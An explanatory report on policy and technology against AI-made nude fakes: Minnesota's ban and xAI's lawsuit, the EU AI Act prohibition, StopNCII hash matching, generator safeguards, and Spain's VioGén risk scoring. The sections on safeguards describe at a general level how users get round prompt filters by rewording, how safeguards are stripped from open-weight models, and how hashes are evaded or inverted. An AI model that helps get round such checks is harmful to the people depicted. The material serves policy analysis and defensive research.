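4. Narrower laws could protect victims equally well.

Under strict scrutiny, a law survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available. xAI concedes that the interest is compelling but disputes that the law uses the least restrictive means.

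The state's first answer is that xAI supplies a tool and only its users speak. It adds that xAI can't speak for those users either, because the company's own terms forbid nudifying real people and it has sued some users for doing so. The state's brief quotes xAI's complaint, which describes Grok's output as images and videos "that users create". That description would help xAI in Amani Al-Khatahtbeh's lawsuit, where the company will want users to be held responsible for the pictures, but it is unhelpful here, where xAI would be better off being treated as a speaker itself. Even so, the state's answer may not help Minnesota much, because a ban on printing presses would restrict speech even though presses are machines.

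On the second step, the state says that it is regulating conduct: whether a tool may have a certain feature. It borrows a comparison from a federal appeals court, which held that selling tools to break copyright locks is no more expressive than selling lock picks to people who burgle bookshops. If that is right, judges should apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

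xAI seems to have the better of this point. A lock pick opens the shop whatever the books are about, whereas nobody can tell whether a picture breaks Minnesota's law without checking whether it shows a breast or a thigh. The state replies that the Supreme Court has sometimes treated a rule as neutral even though officials had to look at the speech to apply it. But the case it cites concerned the location of advertising signs, which is some way from a list of body parts.

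The dispute over whether the law restricts harmless speech is closer. xAI says the law would cover satire and images of shirtless men and people in swimwear. One of its examples, described by Gizmodo, is an AI picture of the American politicians J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The state answers that parody is exempt because no reasonable person would take it for fact, and that a satirist can always use Photoshop.

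The parody answer doesn't quite fit the statute. The test is whether people would believe that the exposed thighs and buttocks belong to the two politicians, and a photorealistic picture might well meet it even if nobody believed that they had taken up sumo. The Photoshop answer is stronger, but it protects satire only by people who can use Photoshop.

Minnesota also treats consent briefly, arguing that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, so the law removes only one way of getting it. This is true of most people, but not of a woman who wants to see how she might look after breast reconstruction, because she can't photograph the result before surgery. A surgeon's software might qualify for the skill exemption, but the law has no specific exemption for medicine.

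Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, contrasts the ban with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld that law in 2020 under strict scrutiny, relying on the law's limits. It applies only to people who share an image intentionally and without consent, and it has seven exemptions, including ones for medical treatment, science and matters of public interest. Masnick thinks people should shun nudify apps and those who use them, but calls the ban "ridiculously overbroad" because it has no comparable limits.

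Minnesota's best reply may be procedural. xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it, so it must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. The company told the court that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the national centre that handles child abuse material, but it gave no figures for the lawful pictures the ban would block. A law can survive this kind of challenge even if several of the challenger's examples are sound, and xAI could still contest particular penalties later.

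xAI points to the Take It Down Act and Minnesota's existing deepfake law as narrower laws. The state objects that these help only after the event, rather than stopping the problem at its source. Somebody must first find the picture, and then either a platform has to cooperate or prosecutors have to identify an offender within their reach.

That is a good argument against the alternatives xAI chose, but not against a narrower ban on tools. A law could forbid the same software but still allow images that the person shown has agreed to, or excuse companies that take effective precautions. The EU's ban does both. If judges apply strict scrutiny, the EU's ban is probably the most damaging comparison for Minnesota.

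### What the courts have decided

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 31 July and again on 4 September. He did not decide whether it violates the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). He refused mainly because xAI had not shown the immediate, irreparable harm that an emergency order requires. The company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) quotes him as saying that xAI would have acted sooner if it had really feared such harm. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State".

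MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that the judge called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later in the case. The ruling therefore endorsed the ban less strongly than the attorney general's celebration suggests.

xAI appealed. It disputed the finding of delay and said that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the law while it considers the appeal. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, as Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes. Judges weigh a challenger's chance of winning when they suspend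 a law, so the order is a bad sign for Minnesota, but it doesn't reveal which part of xAI's argument persuaded them. No later ruling appears to have followed by early December.

The law had some effect while it lasted. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users, and *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Grok had changed in the state before the September ruling. A large company with a lot to lose evidently responds to penalties of this size. The anonymous operators of nudify sites have much less to lose in Minnesota, so xAI's response is weak evidence of how they would act.

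### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists practices that the Act forbids outright. In July 2026 EU lawmakers added to the list AI systems that generate realistic images or recordings of an identifiable person's intimate areas, or of that person in sexually explicit acts, without their consent. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) quotes the German text, which requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. Lawmakers also banned systems that can generate child sexual abuse material, with very narrow exceptions, such as for law enforcement.

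Consent is part of the EU's definition of the offence but is irrelevant in Minnesota. The EU's standard is high enough that none of the 20 nudify sites Gibson and colleagues audited would have met it, because none checked whether the person in the photo had consented.

A company can realistically comply either by refusing to make sexual images of real people or by verifying who is in each photo and what that person has agreed to. Verification would let a woman make a fake nude of herself, which Minnesota's ban does not allow a one-click service to offer. Most makers of general chatbots will presumably find it cheaper to refuse.

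Köver explains that the EU ban covers apps advertised as nudifiers as well as general image generators and chatbots that people can use for the same purpose, though it forbids only the part of those general systems that produces the banned images. A generator is exempt if it has adequate technical safeguards to stop users making such images. Google and OpenAI, for instance, block prompts that ask for a real person naked or in a sexual act.

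How much the exemption covers depends on what "adequate" means, because users can get around these blocks. No generator blocks every attempt, so the exemption would be worthless if a single failure made a system illegal. But if any filter were enough, a nudify site could stay legal by blocking the word "naked". The sensible reading lies between the two and would depend on how often a safeguard fails and how quickly the company fixes it.

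The European Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies therefore have to comply before the Commission has settled its interpretation. The guidelines could clarify whether a picture of someone in a bikini shows "intimate areas". Minnesota's list of body parts makes that question easier to answer, but it also covers a great many pictures that few people would call nude.

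Open-weight models are a harder problem, because anyone can run and alter them at home. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, had warned that holding their developers liable for every misuse would stifle research and leave the market to a few giant companies. Köver reports that under the new rules, someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, has created a new system and is liable for it. This holds the right person responsible, but people who make such modifications often use pseudonyms, and copies of their files keep circulating after the original is gone.

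### Enforcing the EU ban abroad

The fine for a violation can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities enforce the ban together with the Commission's AI Office, and individuals can complain to them or go directly to court. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency is responsible for enforcement. Köver says it has received more than 40 new posts for its duties under the AI Act, which cover much more than nudify tools.

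These fines are a threat to xAI or Google, which have European customers and revenue, but a company in Belize with no assets in Europe can ignore them. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) found that most owners of nudify sites hide their identities, so a regulator may not know whom to fine.

The Commission began with companies it can reach, sending formal questions under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the day the ban took effect. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk that their services fuel gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including children, from downloading illegal apps. Such questions can lead to a formal investigation, but they are not accusations.

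Removing nudify sites from search results could keep many newcomers away, but ISD estimates that about half of the visits to the busiest sites come from people who go straight to the address. Google can do little to stop those visits, and Apple can do little about any tool that is a website.

### A fake that nobody else sees

Suppose a man makes a fake nude of a colleague at home, keeps it on his laptop and shows it to nobody. This is close to the sealed video in the pervert's dilemma, except that the file could leak. The case tests whether a law covers making an image or only spreading one.

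The Take It Down Act doesn't apply to him, because he has published nothing. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women doesn't require member states to punish him either. They must criminalise sharing such images, or threatening to, by June 2027, but the directive leaves the rest to national law. *Generative AI and Gender-Based Violence in Europe* (Balueva and Karagianni, 2026) notes that national laws vary widely and that Greek criminal law, for example, is largely limited to "revenge pornography".

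A growing number of countries punish people who create intimate images of others without consent. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026), a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, compares their laws. In England and Wales, it is a crime to intentionally create an intimate image of someone, or to request one, without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. South Korea punishes creating, possessing, buying, saving or watching such images.

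| Law | Whom it targets | Has the man broken it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's tool ban (suspended) | Whoever runs the service | No, but a one-click service he used has | $500,000 for each use |
| EU tool ban | Mainly whoever supplies the system | Probably not, but the supplier has if its safeguards were inadequate | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| US Take It Down Act | Whoever publishes or threatens to publish | No | 2 years in prison for an image of an adult |
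| England and Wales | Whoever creates or requests the image | Yes | A magistrates' court sentence |
| South Korea | Whoever creates, keeps or watches it | Yes, in several ways | 7 years for creating, 3 for possessing or watching |
| Netherlands | Whoever produces or possesses it | Yes | 1 year |

The EU row includes "probably" because the position on personal use is unclear. The Commission says that nobody may use these systems in the EU, but the AI Act generally exempts people from its duties on users when they act for purely personal purposes. If the man stripped the safeguards from an open model himself, he might count as the maker of a new system, but a market regulator seems very unlikely to investigate him.

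In Minnesota, his colleague's claim under this law depends on which software he used. She could sue a nudify site if he uploaded the photo there, but she would have no claim against anyone if he retouched it by hand. The state argued in its court brief that the injury to a woman's dignity occurs at the moment of nudification, before anyone else sees the picture. That argument is hard to reconcile with the law's distinction, because it implies that the hand-made fake injures her too.

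The exemption makes more sense as a way to reduce the number of fakes, because few people have the patience or skill to make a convincing one by hand. It also protects artists. The English offence, as Bailie describes it, depends on consent and doesn't refer to the tool. It also doesn't require proof of motive, so a defendant can't avoid liability by saying he meant no harm.

The offence of requesting an image also covers people whom a law against creation alone would not. On the 4chan boards, for example, one man supplies a colleague's photo and another makes the fake. South Korea's law covers viewers as well, which suits the chat rooms where many members watched and voted while bots produced the pictures. It is also the harshest of these laws, and most of the suspects Korean police caught in 2024 were teenagers. Three years is only the maximum sentence, but a boy who opens a picture a classmate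 sent him has done something much less serious than the boy who made it.

Some people will object that the state should not punish what a man does alone with his laptop, particularly if they think a private fake is only an elaborate fantasy. This assumes that the fake will stay private, which the colleague cannot check. Guistolise told legislators that when she and her husband go out to dinner, "I look around and wonder, who knows that I am one of them?" Opponents can also object, more seriously, that such a law gives the police a new reason to search private devices. Courts should demand specific evidence before they allow a search.

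In most cases, nobody will find out about a fake that is kept private. The police learn of one when they seize a phone for some other reason, or when a girlfriend finds it. A law against creating such images is most useful then, because prosecutors don't have to prove that the man shared the picture. Minnesota's ban doesn't let them charge him for making it, though a separate proposal, the Minnesota Legislature's *HF 5114* (2026), would make it a crime to nudify someone's image.

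A ban on tools could stop the picture of the colleague from being made, which the criminal offence usually can't do. It is most likely to work on a man acting on impulse, who might give up if his search turned up nothing and his chatbot refused. It will do little to stop a hobbyist who already has a model on his hard drive. Nobody yet knows how many makers belong to each group, and the bans are too new to show it. Minnesota could enforce its law for only two months, and the EU's had been in force for three days by 5 December.

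## Hash matching and safeguards in image generators

Platforms use hash matching to stop abusive pictures that already exist from spreading, a problem that bans on nudify tools do not address. Software compares a short digital fingerprint of each uploaded picture, called a hash, with a list of hashes of known abusive pictures. To prevent new fakes, companies that make image generators take measures such as removing nudes from the training pictures and refusing certain requests.

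### One photo's route through StopNCII

Suppose a woman's former boyfriend threatens to post a nude photo she once sent him. If she still has the photo, she can use StopNCII (NCII stands for "non-consensual intimate images"), a service that Meta developed with SWGfL, a British online-safety charity. On its website, she confirms that the photo shows her, is nude or sexual, and was taken when she was an adult. Software then computes the photo's hash on her phone. StopNCII stores the hash but never receives the photo, which she can delete afterwards.

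StopNCII shares the hash with participating companies. If her former boyfriend tries to post the photo on one of their platforms, the platform computes the hash of his upload and compares it with the hashes from StopNCII. If it matches one, the platform reviews the upload against its own rules and decides whether to remove it. According to StopNCII's *FAQ*, nobody else sees her picture when she creates the hash, but a moderator may well see the copy he uploads.

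A woman who submits a hash to StopNCII refuses publication in advance, whereas a removal request comes only after strangers may have saved the picture. She can later withdraw the hash, although companies that already have it may keep blocking the picture. Anyone who appears in an intimate picture can hash it, even if other people are in it too, but a friend cannot do so on her behalf. StopNCII cannot enforce these conditions because it never sees the picture. This protects her privacy, but it also lets someone lie and add a picture that isn't intimate or doesn't show them.

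An American service called Take It Down, which shares its name with the federal law, does the same for pictures of people under 18.

### Counting the bits that differ

StopNCII uses two kinds of hash for photos, PhotoDNA and PDQ. PDQ, which Meta released in 2019, turns any image into 256 bits (ones and zeros), as *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) explains. It first shrinks the picture to a 64 by 64 grid of brightness values, discarding colour and fine detail. It then uses a mathematical step called a discrete cosine transform to describe the grid as a mixture of wave patterns, some broad (such as light at the top and dark at the bottom) and some fine. PDQ keeps 256 of the broad patterns and writes a 1 for each pattern whose value is above the median of the 256 and a 0 for the rest.

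The hash is therefore a rough record of where the picture is light and dark. Saving the photo at a lower quality or a smaller size hardly changes that pattern, so most of the bits stay the same. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their hashes differ. For example, the short strings 10110010 and 10010011 differ in two positions.

Suppose a platform treats two pictures as the same if their 256-bit hashes differ by 31 bits or fewer. If every bit were an independent coin flip, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would differ by 256 × ½ = 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8 bits. A difference of 31 bits is about 12 standard deviations below the average, and the chance of a difference that small or smaller is roughly 1 in 10³⁷. A platform that compared a billion uploads with two million hashes would make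 2 × 10¹⁵ comparisons and could expect no accidental matches.

The bits in real pictures' hashes are not independent. Many photos of people have a similar layout, such as a pale figure in the middle of a darker room, so unrelated photos share more bits than coin flips would. Suppose the 256 bits carried only as much information as 64 coin flips, each counted four times. The average difference would still be 128, but the standard deviation would double to 16, and about one comparison in 26 billion would match by accident. The same platform would then get roughly 76,000 false matches. The figure of 64 is invented, but the example shows how much the reassuring result depends on independence. A platform can find its real error rate only by checking matches among its own uploads.

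A higher limit catches more copies that someone has cropped or filtered, but it flags more harmless pictures. People can also cause missed matches and false matches on purpose. Researchers have altered pictures so that they look almost the same but no longer match, and have altered harmless pictures so that they match a hash on a list.

For videos, StopNCII uses MD5, a cryptographic hash that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. An unaltered copy always matches, and an accidental false match is very unlikely. But if someone trims a second from the end or saves the video in another format, the new file won't match. StopNCII advises people to hash a few screenshots alongside the video. These may catch the still image that a platform displays before the video plays, but they won't catch the re-saved video itself.

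### How much StopNCII blocks

In November 2025 StopNCII's list covered two million images, 97% more than a year earlier, and the service had handled over 785,000 cases, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). These figures indicate demand for the service, not how often it blocks an image, because people may never try to post most of the images on the list.

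By the end of August 2025, platforms participating in StopNCII had matched 37,772 uploads to its list of hashes, confirmed that they broke the rules and blocked them. The list then held about 1.85 million hashes, or 49 for every blocked upload. That ratio doesn't measure how often StopNCII fails, because if a man threatens to share an image but never does, there is nothing to block. But the matches also exclude altered copies that the software missed and everything on sites that don't take part, so the share of abusive uploads that StopNCII stops is unknown.

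Counts from different companies are also hard to combine. Microsoft reported that by August 2024 it had used StopNCII's hashes to act on 268,899 images in Bing's search results. That is seven times the number of blocked uploads a year later, so the two totals evidently count different things.

### Ofcom's measure

Ofcom's first specific recommendation that platforms use hash matching for intimate images of adults took effect on 30 September 2026. The measure, set out in *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), applies to pornography services, file-sharing services and services with more than 700,000 monthly British users if they are at high risk of intimate image abuse. It also covers large services at medium risk, and a companion measure applies to search engines.

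These services should check both new uploads and pictures they already host. For photos, they should use a perceptual hash such as PDQ, which tolerates small changes. For videos, they may use exact matching if their hash list has no perceptual hashes.

Because StopNCII can't check what people submit, the rules also call for platforms to review the picture the first time an upload matches an unverified hash. Platforms can remove later matches automatically if they are confident enough in the system. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) recommends more human review where the hashes are unverified or the matching is loose. It accepts less review where the platform trusts its results and a delay would leave a harmful picture online.

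A reviewer will easily spot that someone has hashed a picture of a politician giving a speech. A vindictive man who hashes the photos his former partner sells is much harder to spot, because the reviewer sees a nude that matches the list and cannot tell whether the person in it agreed to its being shared. The British rules at least include appeals as a safeguard, unlike the US Take It Down Act.

The *Explanatory Memorandum to Draft Amendments to the Illegal Content Codes of Practice*, from the British technology ministry (DSIT), explains that the measure's recommended steps are not mandatory in themselves. A company can use another method if it can show that this meets the same legal duties. Ofcom (2026) warned in September that companies that breach those duties could face fines.

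Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 18 May concludes that hash matching effectively detects intimate images shared without consent, and aims for platforms to use a list at least as good as StopNCII's. But DSIT acknowledges "a lack of robust quantitative evidence" on the measure's effects. Support was broad among the roughly 50 organisations and individuals who commented on the proposal, though some worried that unverified hashes would lead platforms to flag innocent pictures. A public test with known numbers of altered copies and harmless pictures would help settle how often this happens.

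Cost is a weaker objection. Ofcom estimated that upkeep would cost a service between £5,000 and £88,000 a year. The chief executive of OnlyFans told a parliamentary committee in 2024 that the first phase of joining StopNCII had taken about 80 hours of engineering time, followed by four or five hours of maintenance a month. Those hours don't include the time moderators spend reviewing matches, but the software itself seems affordable for a site that makes money from sexual images.

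By 26 October Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk and had opened investigations into the providers of two adult services it did not name. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that several services were adopting StopNCII's system. Several others had blocked British visitors instead. Blocking makes the site harder for a victim's colleagues in Britain to reach, but the picture stays online for people elsewhere and for anyone in Britain who uses a VPN.

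### Pictures the list cannot catch

A woman can hash a picture only if she has a copy. Someone who has heard that a fake of her exists in a private group, as many South Korean students did, may have nothing to submit. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*, a woman in touch with survivors says they feel they must "start trawling the internet" for pictures of themselves. An Ofcom official replied that victims would need to report an image only once. That is an improvement on reporting it to ten platforms, but a woman still has to find the image first.

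AI also makes the list less useful because each run of a nudify tool produces a new picture with a new hash. A second fake from the same photograph might still match the first, because the pose and background stay the same and PDQ records only the rough layout. A fake from another photograph, or one that puts her in an invented scene, almost certainly won't. Hashing works best against a fixed set of stolen pictures, but a man with a nudify tool can keep making new fakes.

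StopNCII also has no effect on sites that don't take part, and a forum that exists to trade sexual fakes has little reason to join unless a regulator or supplier can put pressure on it. Private messages are another gap. Ofcom's enforcement programme focuses on adult sites and instant messaging, but the new measure covers only content that users communicate publicly, and StopNCII does not work on encrypted services.

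### Can someone rebuild the photo from its hash?

People who hash intimate pictures rely on the hashes revealing nothing, and the Take It Down service told its users that nobody could reverse-engineer a picture from its hash. Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) tested that claim in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*. They trained a neural network on 1,000 photos of celebrities, each paired with its hash, until it could draw a face from a hash alone. Training took about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. The rebuilt faces often had the right hair colour, hair length and face shape, and sometimes showed some of the background.

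Hawkes and colleagues conclude that people should treat hashes almost as carefully as the pictures themselves, but their measurements for PDQ are less alarming. They hashed each rebuilt face and compared the result with the hash of the original. With PDQ, 54.8% of the bits matched on average. Random guessing would match 50%, yet the paper treats 50% agreement as recovering half of an image's features. The best reconstruction matched 69.5% of the bits, leaving 78 that differed, so a platform that allows at most 31 differing bits would not recognise it as the same picture.

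Other measures in the study gave higher scores, and PhotoDNA hashes produced closer reconstructions than PDQ hashes. Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how closely two unrelated celebrity portraits would match, since portraits have a lot in common. The test also favored the network because it only had to reconstruct faces. On the other hand, a thief could use more computing power and training data than the study's one old graphics card and 1,000 pictures.

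The promise that a hash reveals nothing is therefore false, though this attack does not seem to have produced a recognisable copy of a nude. An attacker would also have to obtain the hash. Hawkes and colleagues advise people to submit pictures only if they are already online or likely to appear soon. A woman whose former boyfriend is threatening to post her pictures meets that condition, and the risk of a vague reconstruction is small compared with the risk that he posts the originals. The advice matters more for someone considering hashing all her intimate pictures as a precaution.

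Private set intersection could reduce the risk. This cryptographic method lets two parties find the items on both their lists without revealing the rest. A platform would learn that a picture it hosts is on the victims' list, but it would not see the hashes of pictures that nobody had uploaded to it. Hawkes and colleagues propose this for removal services, though they had yet to develop a version that could handle the billions of pictures on a large platform.

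### Preventing the fake

Developers can try to limit a generator's ability to produce nudes by using a nudity detector to find and delete such pictures before training, since a model trained on few pictures of naked bodies draws them badly. But any nudes the detector misses stay in the training data. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that one such detector was between 74.68% and 78.31% accurate across three sets of pictures. Even among pictures chosen because the nudity was obvious, the detector missed 21.06% in one set and 24.78% in another, which was drawn from LAION, a collection of web images that developers have used to train generators.

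Developers can also remove a concept from a finished model, a process called unlearning. They adjust the model's parameters so that a request for a naked woman produces, say, a clothed one, while trying to leave its other abilities intact. To test this, researchers ask the altered model for nudes and use a detector to count how many it produces. If the detector misses a fifth or a quarter of them, the removal will look more successful than it is.

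Both methods also remove life drawing and medical illustration. They target nudity in general, although the abuse lies in combining a nude body with a real person's face. A developer could instead try to make the model unable to depict particular people, but nobody can list every schoolgirl who might become a victim.

A company that runs the generator itself can also check the request and refuse if the words suggest a sexual image of a real person. Users get around such filters by rewording the request, so the filter has to consider any photo submitted with it as well as the words.

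The company can also run a classifier on the finished picture before the user sees it. This check is harder to evade by rewording the prompt, because the classifier examines the picture itself. It can help enforce a rule that the service never returns a nude or sexual version of an uploaded photo of a person. The service doesn't need to know whether the person consented, because it refuses in every case. This means it also refuses the few people who want such a picture of themselves.

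Safeguards like these depend on the operator wanting them. Offlimits (2025), a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, tested nudify sites with AI-made photos of people who don't exist, including two children. None of the sites checked for consent. A few displayed a message that the service was not suitable for photos of minors, but most of the sites it tried did nothing to block such photos.

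Some proposals protect the photo instead of restricting the generator. Before posting a picture, a woman could run it through software that changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice but enough to spoil a generator's edits. *BODYBENCH* (2026) evaluates such defences against nudification by inpainting. The protection is fixed once she posts the photo, so an abuser can save it and wait for a tool that the protection doesn't affect. These defences also do nothing for the years of unprotected photos that most people already have online.

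Provenance marks record that AI made a picture. Some are signed information attached to the file, which is lost if someone takes a screenshot. Others are patterns hidden in the pixels, which survive more editing but not all of it. A mark can help a platform label a fake or help investigators identify which company's generator produced it. It could also help a teacher convince her school that a picture is fake. But a fake nude can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a label prevents little of the harm. A missing mark also doesn't show that a picture is real, since nudify sites have no reason to add one.

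### When the user controls the model

Most of these safeguards depend on a company controlling access to the model, and no company does when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

| Safeguard | On a company's service | On a user's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | The company controls the filter | The user can leave the filter out |
| Checking finished pictures | The company controls the classifier | The user can leave the classifier out |
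| Filtering the training pictures | The model draws nudes badly | The weakness remains until someone trains the model further |
| Removing a concept | The model resists requests for it | Further training may bring the concept back |
| Provenance marks | The company can mark every picture | The user can often leave the mark out |

Training-data filtering and concept removal last longer than the other safeguards because they change the model itself. But once one skilled person shares an add-on file that restores a missing ability, everyone else can download it.

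Researchers are trying to build safeguards that are harder to remove. *Patronus* (2025) addresses attackers who have full access to a model's parameters, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, propose a guardrail inside the generator to reduce misuse of open-weight models. Even a perfect safeguard would not change the older models that hobbyists already have.

### Why a detector cannot see consent

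A woman may post a nude photo of herself on a subscription site, and a subscriber may copy it to a public forum. The two files can be identical, so a detector that looks only at the image can't approve one and reject the other. Consent depends on what she agreed to and with whom, which the image doesn't show. A hash on StopNCII's list does at least show that somebody has objected.

A platform that relies on a nudity detector alone will remove nude pictures that people chose to publish, along with paintings and breastfeeding photos. It will also miss abuse that involves no nudity, such as a fake that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. A more accurate detector would make fewer mistakes about nudity but would not solve either problem.

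Children, unlike adults, cannot consent to a sexual image, so when a detector correctly recognises such an image of a child, platforms need no further evidence about consent. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November recommends that some services use technology to find previously unidentified child abuse images. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on using such technology for a wider range of harms. If it proposes this for intimate images of adults, platforms will need evidence about consent from outside the picture, such as a complaint or signs that a real person's photo has been altered by AI.

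### The nudes that train the detectors

Developers train nudity detectors on pictures of naked people and rarely ask those people for permission. Researchers typically scrape the pictures from the internet or reuse a collection somebody else scraped, according to *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, by Cintaqia, Arya and colleagues. Their systematic review of computing papers found that researchers had in some cases also distributed nude images they had collected without consent, and the paper argues that doing so perpetuates image-based sexual abuse.

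The problem also affects collections that have nothing to do with nudity. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) found pictures taken up women's skirts and voyeuristic beach pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for teaching computers to recognise everyday objects. The women had not agreed to be photographed, let alone to have the pictures used in research.

In October 2025, the AI Incident Database's *NudeNet* entry recorded reports that NudeNet, a collection made for training nudity detectors, contained child sexual abuse images, some showing victims whom investigators had already identified. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which discovered the images, looked at 50 academic projects and found that 13 had used the collection and 29 had used NudeNet's classifier or model. The collection went offline after the Centre's notification, but this did not remove the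 copies researchers had already downloaded.

A fair test of a nudity detector needs pictures it has never seen, so researchers have a reason to collect new ones for each study. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) used 3,043 professional and amateur pornographic images from 15 Reddit communities, chosen from recent posts to reduce the chance that existing detectors had trained on them. This is a sound way to run the test, but it is likely to include amateur pictures posted without the subject's consent, and even the people who posted their own had agreed only to put them on Reddit.

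In slides for EvalEval, a 2024 workshop on evaluating AI, members of the group behind the review wrote that there was "not a better solution right now" but that researchers could work more carefully. A year later, they called on the field to stop using nude images without consent.

There are alternatives for at least some of this work. Wang and colleagues released only the written prompts and risk labels from their safety tests and withheld the images. This protects the people pictured from further distribution of their images, but doesn't address how the images were obtained. Researchers could also pay adults who agree to this specific use and let them withdraw later. Such a collection would be smaller and more expensive, and if only certain kinds of people volunteered, the detector might work less well on images of everyone else. A company or research funder can absorb these disadvantages,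 whereas scraping puts the burden on people who don't know they are in the collection.

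## Predicting domestic violence from police and hospital records

When a woman reports that her partner has beaten her, police have to estimate what he will do next, usually within hours, because no force has enough officers to guard everyone. Spanish police use VioGén, a system the interior ministry introduced in July 2007, to score the risk that the same man will attack the woman again. Her score largely determines how much police protection she gets. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which sets the current rules, counts more than 831,500 women and over 7.1 million assessments since the system began.

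### From 35 answers to a risk level

When a woman reports abuse, an officer interviews her and fills in a form with 35 questions about the violence, the man's behaviour and history, the woman's circumstances, any children, and aggravating factors such as her belief that he could kill her. The officer answers each question yes, no or don't know, and is supposed to check her account against witnesses, documents and other sources. The officer must complete the form before the woman leaves the station but has up to 72 hours to correct it.

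Each "yes" adds a fixed number of points, and the software totals them:

score = (weight 1 × answer 1) + (weight 2 × answer 2) + … + (weight 35 × answer 35)

A "yes" counts as 1 and a "no" as 0. "Don't know" apparently also counts as 0, so an interview with many of these answers will tend to produce a low score.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, describes how researchers used earlier cases to set the weights for version 4.0 of the form. They followed 3,907 women, who had reported abuse in the autumn of 2015, until the end of April 2016, and gave more points to answers more strongly linked to a new attack. They also raised the weights of 13 items they considered warning signs of homicide. The theoretical maximum score in that version was 77.019. A score above 21.886 meant medium risk, and one above 45.284 meant extreme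 risk.

VioGén is therefore a statistical formula, similar to those insurers use to price policies. According to the 2025 rules, it contains no machine learning and its cut-off points do not change as it runs. It can't identify a warning sign that isn't on the form, but anyone who has the weights can check a score by hand.

Since 2019 the software has used some of the same answers to calculate a separate homicide score. López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues built the score by comparing women whose partners had killed them with women who had reported non-lethal violence (*Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain*, 2021). They found 13 answers that were more common in the first group. Each adds points equal to its odds ratio, a measure of how much more common it was. A man's threats of suicide add 8.087 points and his money or work problems add 6.324, for a total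 of 14.411, which is above the high-risk threshold of 12.883. Extreme jealousy (1.507) and controlling behaviour (1.725) total 3.232, the highest score that still counts as low. If the homicide score is high, the system can raise a woman's risk level above the one her main score gave her.

Each level adds compulsory police measures to those for the levels below it. The table's figures for active cases come from the Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025).

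| Level | Main protection it adds | Police reassess within | Active cases, 31 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Emergency numbers, safety advice, calls or visits | 60 days with a court order in force, 90 without | 89,006 |
| Medium | Occasional checks at her home, work and children's school; an escort to court if needed | 30 days | 14,753 |
| High | Frequent random checks on the man's movements; a request for an electronic tag | 7 days | 988 |
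| Extreme | A permanent police guard; close surveillance of the man | 72 hours | 23 |

About 85% of the women's cases were at the lowest level, where protection consists mainly of information and contact. Only 23 of the 104,770 cases included a permanent guard.

### The 2025 revision and the officer's part

Until 30 June 2025 VioGén had a fifth level, "unappreciated risk", below low. The ministry abolished it, conceding that the name did not fit cases in which serious attacks followed. Women who would have received that label are now rated low risk. Changing the label doesn't make the formula more accurate, but it may matter in court. In 2016 VioGén rated the risk to Stefany González Escarraman, a 26-year-old living near Seville, as negligible after her husband had punched and choked her. A judge refused her a restraining order, citing the score and her husband's lack of a criminal record.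 About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) recounts the case and reports that her family won a judgment against the state in 2020.

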